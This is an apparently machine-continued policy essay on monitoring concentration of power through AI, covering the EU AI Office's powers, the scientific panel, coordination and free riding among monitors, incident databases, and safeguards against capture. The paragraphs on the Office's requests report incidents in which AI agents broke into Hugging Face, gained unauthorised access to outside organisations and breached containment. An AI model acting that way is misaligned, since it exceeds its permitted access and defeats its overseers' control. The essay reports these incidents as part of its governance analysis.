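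An index of power is closer to an ESG rating, and monitors may never agree on how to define one. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose imposing a standard definition on ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. The same objections apply to an index of AI power, which is at a much earlier stage. Monitors could instead keep their own definitions and publish the score for each component, so that readers can see whether two indices disagree about the facts or only about what to include. Agreeing on even a few shared definitions would take time and money.

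Disclosing components would also make shadow monitors easier to recognise, though not always. A body that wanted to play down OpenAI's power could do so with correct figures, by publishing a ranking of compute owners, where OpenAI hardly appears, and leaving out the ranking of users. The best defence is probably for other monitors to publish both rankings side by side and explain why they differ.

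Kelley suggests two practices for election observers that AI monitors could also adopt. The first is to include a statement of conflicts of interest in every report. The second is to agree on a waiting period before anyone announces a verdict, because observers competing for attention sometimes announce theirs before officials have finished counting the votes. A delay of a few weeks would give AI monitors time to compare their figures and correct simple mistakes. It would also give a company time to pressure them, so they would have to set the publication date in advance and keep to it.

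Legislators' response to an alarm should depend on how many monitors have raised it. With the probabilities above, a two-alarm rule has about a 57% chance of producing at least one false alarm in ten quiet years, compared with 8% for a three-alarm rule. Two alarms would be a reasonable trigger for a public hearing or a demand for company records, since either would do little harm if the monitors were wrong. Breaking up a company or seizing control of its data centres would do a great deal of harm, so these steps should need at least three alarms and a check of the evidence behind them.

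## Combining an official body with independent monitors, and the cost of coordination

An official body can obtain data that nobody else can, while independent monitors are harder to silence all at once and can catch each other's mistakes. A mixed arrangement is meant to keep both advantages. One body with legal power collects the data, and several others interpret the data and can raise an alarm without the official body's permission.

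The United States has long monitored campaign finance in roughly this way. Federal candidates have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports, and newspapers and nonprofits such as OpenSecrets analyse them. In spring 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to enforce the law, but it went on publishing the reports, so outside analysis could continue. AI companies' records would be harder to share, because many contain trade secrets. Combining an official body with independent monitors of AI power would need rules on who may see which records, and the monitors' independence would depend largely on those rules.

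Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan of this kind for AI power, though some proposals come close. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call their design "federalized" as well as polycentric, and borrow from constitutions that divide authority between central and local governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway, joined by 20 other countries, want an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs the idea, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. The most developed example, in the EU's AI Act, is already in force.

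### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explain the main provisions:

| Article | What it allows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Asking the Commission to use its powers | National market surveillance authorities |
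| 89 | Complaining about a model's developer | Companies that build products on the model |
| 90 | Issuing a "qualified alert" about a model | The scientific panel |
| 91 | Demanding documents and information | The Commission, including on the panel's behalf |
| 92 | Evaluating a model, with access to source code if necessary | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| 93 | Requiring safeguards, or the model's withdrawal from the market | The Commission |

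The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, had amended the Act to postpone many rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That makes it clearer who is to blame if a problem is missed, but it reduces redundancy, because a national authority can't step in if the Office neglects such a system.

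The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama reports in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) that they went to dozens of companies.

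OpenAI and Anthropic later received more specific requests, about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

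The same incidents may have exposed a limit to this power. The Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before releasing a model, and lawyers argue that the exemption covers such incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report similar ones in future. The exemption is also a problem for monitoring the concentration of power. A developer that kept its best model for its own use could gain a large advantage, and the Office might have fewer grounds to ask about that model than about one on sale to the public.

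The Office is also small. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The Act also provides for a panel of outside experts, so the AI Office doesn't have to notice every danger itself. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or when a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

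Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and the AI Office has no right to stop them from sending it. An alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel adopts rules that count silence as agreement.

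In most other respects the panel depends on the body it is supposed to alert. To obtain company data, it needs a rapporteur appointed by the Commission and the consent of 20 of its members, a third of the total. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office approves the request and the Commission obtains the data, only the rapporteur and two colleagues may see them, for a limited time. The Office also provides half of the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement for its own rules of procedure.

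The Office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it, starting when it receives the alert or, if it asks for further information, when it receives that. The rules require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. This requirement doesn't expressly cover alerts, so the public might never learn of one that the Office had closed.

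The Commission can dismiss members only on certain grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality. But terms last two years, and the rules set no conditions for refusing to renew a member's term. A member who wanted to stay would have some reason to avoid annoying the Commission.

So far the panel has worked less formally. It supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. An alert would have added little because the Office was already investigating, and nobody can yet tell how the Office would treat an alert it didn't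 want.

Members can still speak in public as individuals. The European Commission's list of members includes Maarten Herbosch, who criticised the Act's reporting rules in October, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. Such members bring outside knowledge to the panel. But if many people belong to both the panel and the independent monitors, agreement between the panel and the monitors is weaker evidence than it looks.

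### Whether these powers cover the concentration of power

The EU AI Act only marginally covers the concentration of power through AI. Developers must document how much computing each model's training took, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office can learn the size of a training run, but it has no clear right to ask how many chips a company owns in total, or to see the contracts between cloud companies and AI developers that the US Federal Trade Commission obtained. These rules don't apply to a company that owns data centres but doesn't offer a model in the EU.

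The panel's alerts are similarly limited, because they have to be about a model. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so the panel could arguably issue an alert about a model that made mass surveillance much cheaper. It would have much more trouble issuing one about a company that became dominant by buying data centres, or about an intelligence service, since the Act exempts national security.

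The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions the concentration of power only as an example of other risks they might need to consider. The panel's first work programme covers largely the same four risks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues attribute such gaps to the Act's design, which sorts AI mainly by how people use it and gives less weight to who controls it upstream.

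The panel could still take up the subject. In November the Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, and the Commission chose them partly for their skill in measuring compute. In October the panel also discussed AI systems that improve themselves, which could let one company get far ahead of its competitors. For the panel to monitor power properly, legislators could also require companies to report their computing capacity, major supply contracts and internal use of unreleased models, and let the panel issue alerts about companies as well as models.

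### Links, requests and definitions

Independent monitors have to share data and compare results, and the number of possible connections grows quickly. If each of *n* monitors deals directly with every other, there are *n(n − 1)/2* links, because each of the *n* has *n − 1* partners and this counts every pair twice. If they all go through a central hub, there are only *n*:

| Monitors | Direct links | Links through one hub |
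|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

A hub saves no links when there are three monitors, but it saves many when there are twenty. It is also the obvious place to attack, since, as Cihon and colleagues warn, a central institution gives lobbyists a single target. If the hub serving ten monitors closes, all ten links disappear, whereas if one of ten directly linked monitors closes, the other nine keep the 36 links between them. Two hubs in different countries would need 20 links for ten monitors, fewer than half the 45 needed to link them directly, and the monitors could continue with either hub alone.

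A hub would also save companies work. If ten monitors each asked five companies for the same data, they would make 50 requests. With a hub, each company would report once and the hub would send the combined results to each monitor, for a total of 15 transfers.

Some evidence suggests that overlap raises costs for the firms that have to comply. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) examines partnerships between Chinese public bodies and private contractors. Redundancy among government agencies was associated with higher compliance costs for the contractors, though the relationship was not linear. The comparison applies only to monitors with legal rights, since an AI company can ignore a letter from a nonprofit with little consequence.

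Agencies often share legal authority that they don't all use. *Duplicative Delegations* finds that American statutes frequently give several agencies the same authority, mostly by accident or as a side effect, and that duplication and conflict would follow if every agency used it. Unused authority adds no costs for companies, but it doesn't help detect concentration of power either.

Monitors that use different definitions can't simply add up their results. California's law on AI transparency, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds only the EU's. The categories of harm also differ. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that SB 53's "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

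Coordination can be difficult even within one institution. The European Commission treats ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act, so one team supervises the service while the AI Office supervises the models behind it. Uuk summarises a proposal by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald that the two teams link their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

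### When each monitor expects another to look

Free riding is a less visible problem, because when each monitor leaves an investigation to the others, nobody sees that it was never done. A game simpler than Ting's shows how several monitors can do worse than one.

Suppose that investigating a suspicious deal costs a monitor 1, and that every monitor values exposure of the truth at 4, whoever does the work. A lone monitor would investigate. If there are several and none knows what the rest are doing, each is tempted to save its money. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each investigates with a probability that makes looking and waiting equally attractive. Waiting risks a loss of 4 if nobody else looks, and looking costs 1 for certain, so the chance that none of the others looks must be one in four. The chance that nobody looks at all is then:

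*P(nobody looks) = (1/4)^(n/(n − 1))*

This chance is zero with one monitor, about 6% with two, 13% with three, 18% with five and 21% with ten. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes the same effect among institutions that must each approve a law. Because each reads proposals closely only some of the time, a bad one occasionally passes unexamined, and the results can be worse than with a single reviewer.

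The game leaves out the credit that a monitor gets for its work. If each monitor that investigated gained 0.5 in reputation or future grants, the chance that none of the five investigated would fall from 18% to about 7%. Monitors can also share a list of who is investigating what, which would expose the gaps, but if the list became public, companies could use it to choose which monitor to pressure. It might be enough to list only the subjects that nobody was covering.

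Monitors sometimes do more monitoring when they don't coordinate. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators of a firm that can inflate its costs and keep the difference. More monitoring reduces what the firm can gain from cheating, so the regulators can get efficient work from it more cheaply. When they act separately, this gives each an extra reason to monitor, and in the paper's leading example the extra monitoring outweighs free riding. The firm cheats less than it would under one regulator, but it also makes less effort to reduce its costs, and full coordination would be better still. The regulators have this extra motive because they set the firm's payments and cost targets. Monitors of AI power would have no such authority, so free riding is more likely to reduce their monitoring overall.

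Ting found that a government may not need overlapping agencies if it can take a task away from one that performs badly. The threat of losing its role could make an idle monitor of AI power work harder. But the government could use the same threat against a monitor that investigated more thoroughly than officials wanted.

### What overlapping incident databases show

Public databases of AI incidents already overlap. The AI Incident Database, which takes reports from the public and has human editors, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to search the news, shows a sharper increase since January 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. Because both rely heavily on the press, their shared upward trend is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. If journalists wrote more about AI, both counts could rise without any increase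 in harm.

The databases also need to agree on what belongs in them. The OECD separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Its entry on the concentration of compute counts as a hazard, so a database of actual harms would have left it out. A reader comparing the two might conclude that only one database's maintainers took the subject seriously.

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can use the same criteria while keeping their own laws on who must report and what happens afterwards. This modest coordination makes duplication more useful, because comparing overlapping records can help estimate how many incidents every monitor missed.

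Comparing two databases that use the same definition gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed, which a single database cannot provide. Suppose one records 300 incidents in a year, the other records 400, and 120 appear in both. The larger database contains 120 of the smaller one's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 1,000, of which 420 are in neither database. The real total is probably higher, because databases that rely on the press tend to include the same well-reported cases.

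Schwab and colleagues also cite a finding that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. In this respect, incident reporting is a poor model for monitoring the concentration of power, which may happen through dozens of purchases, contracts and appointments, none of which looks like an incident. A monitor of power needs records of these small steps.

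### Four design choices

The official body could hold back data that embarrassed its government or a favoured company. To prevent this, it could be required to send everything it had collected to all accredited monitors on a fixed date, without deciding case by case what to release. The EU does almost the reverse, since the AI Office judges each of the panel's requests and at most three panel members see the answer.

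Automatic release makes leaks more likely. If each of ten monitors had a 2% chance of leaking data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%, and companies would cite a leak as a reason to end the arrangement. Monitors could work with the most sensitive records on secure machines that prevent copying, and publish only conclusions and rounded figures. These precautions would not protect them against a company that reported false data.

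Copies in another jurisdiction protect against deletion and closure. Schwab and colleagues, for example, deposit dated snapshots of their dataset with Zenodo, a public archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, so that anyone can see whether an earlier version has changed. But they release the individual legal provisions only on request, so an outsider could rebuild only part of the work from the archive. Copies of confidential company records would need stronger protection. Monitors could encrypt them and divide the key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three of them, but no fewer, could decrypt the records.

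Publication from abroad worked for Argentina's inflation because new prices appeared online every day, but a foreign archive of chip records would hold only past data and become less useful with every new data centre. It also wouldn't reveal that officials had altered figures before depositing them. And the home government might refuse to let companies' secrets leave the country, especially if it regarded AI as a matter of national security.

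Monitors could agree on how to count chips, owners and users, then decide independently whether the results were worrying. This would address confusion but not secrecy. Disagreements would be easier to interpret, and a rule based on how many monitors raise an alarm would be counting answers to the same question. However, the monitors could share a blind spot. If they all measured power by ownership of compute, they would all overlook companies that rent it, such as OpenAI. It would be safer to agree on a small core of definitions, review them regularly and let each monitor add its own indicators.

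Somebody also has to decide which monitors receive the data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can get unpublished data from very large online platforms, but a national regulator has to approve them first. A similar rule for monitoring the concentration of power through AI would let a government deny data to its critics.

Accreditation by peers would take that decision away from the government. National human rights institutions already use such a system. A committee of four of them, one from each region of the world, judges whether the others are independent enough of their governments, and its review led to Venezuela's institution being downgraded in 2016. But peers can reject newcomers who compete for the same grants, or avoid criticizing one another. If shadow monitors gained a majority, they could also admit more shadow monitors and expel the other members. Published criteria,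 a right of appeal to a court and a limit on the number of members with the same main funder would make a takeover harder.

### If the official body is captured

The main objection to a mixed arrangement is that whoever captures the official body can cut off everyone else's data. The independent monitors might then be even worse off than if the official body had never existed. While the monitors receive good data every quarter, donors have little reason to pay for satellite images or for people who can estimate chip sales from company accounts, and the monitors may gradually lose those skills.

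Suppose monitors that rely on public data detect 40% of dangerous increases in power, and that access to official data raises this to 80%. If the official body cuts off access, monitors that have kept up their old methods return to 40%, but those that have let these methods lapse detect only 10%. If the chance of being cut off is one in ten, even monitors that have let their methods lapse detect 73% on average, so using official data looks like a clear improvement over 40%.

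That average is misleading, because a government is most likely to cut off the data when it is itself gathering power. If the chance of a cutoff during a real power grab were 80%, monitors that had stopped maintaining their methods for working without official data would detect only 24% of such cases, which is worse than having no official data at all. Monitors that had maintained those methods would detect 48%. In this example, official data never leave monitors worse off as long as they maintain those methods. Donors could therefore reserve part of their money for work from public sources, even in years when it seems to add nothing.

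The law could also require companies to send their reports to the official body and the accredited monitors at the same time, as platforms give data directly to approved researchers under the Digital Services Act. The official body would still write the questions and punish companies that did not answer, but someone who took control of it could not block the reports to the monitors. A captured body might decline to punish anyone, and companies might then stop reporting, but the monitors would at least know as soon as a report missed its usual date.

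False figures are more dangerous than missing ones because they don't alert monitors to a problem. A captured official body would struggle to falsify data that monitors receive directly from companies, but it could encourage a favoured company to understate its capacity. Monitors could compare the company's reports with electricity use, building permits and Nvidia's sales, which would reveal a large understatement but not a small one.

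All these protections depend on a law that the legislature could repeal, although a repeal would have to happen in public and would probably take longer than replacing the head of an agency. That risk is a reason to have the copies, the foreign partners and the independent methods in place before anyone proposes a repeal. It is not a reason to prefer a single official monitor, which would also lose its compelled access if the law were repealed.
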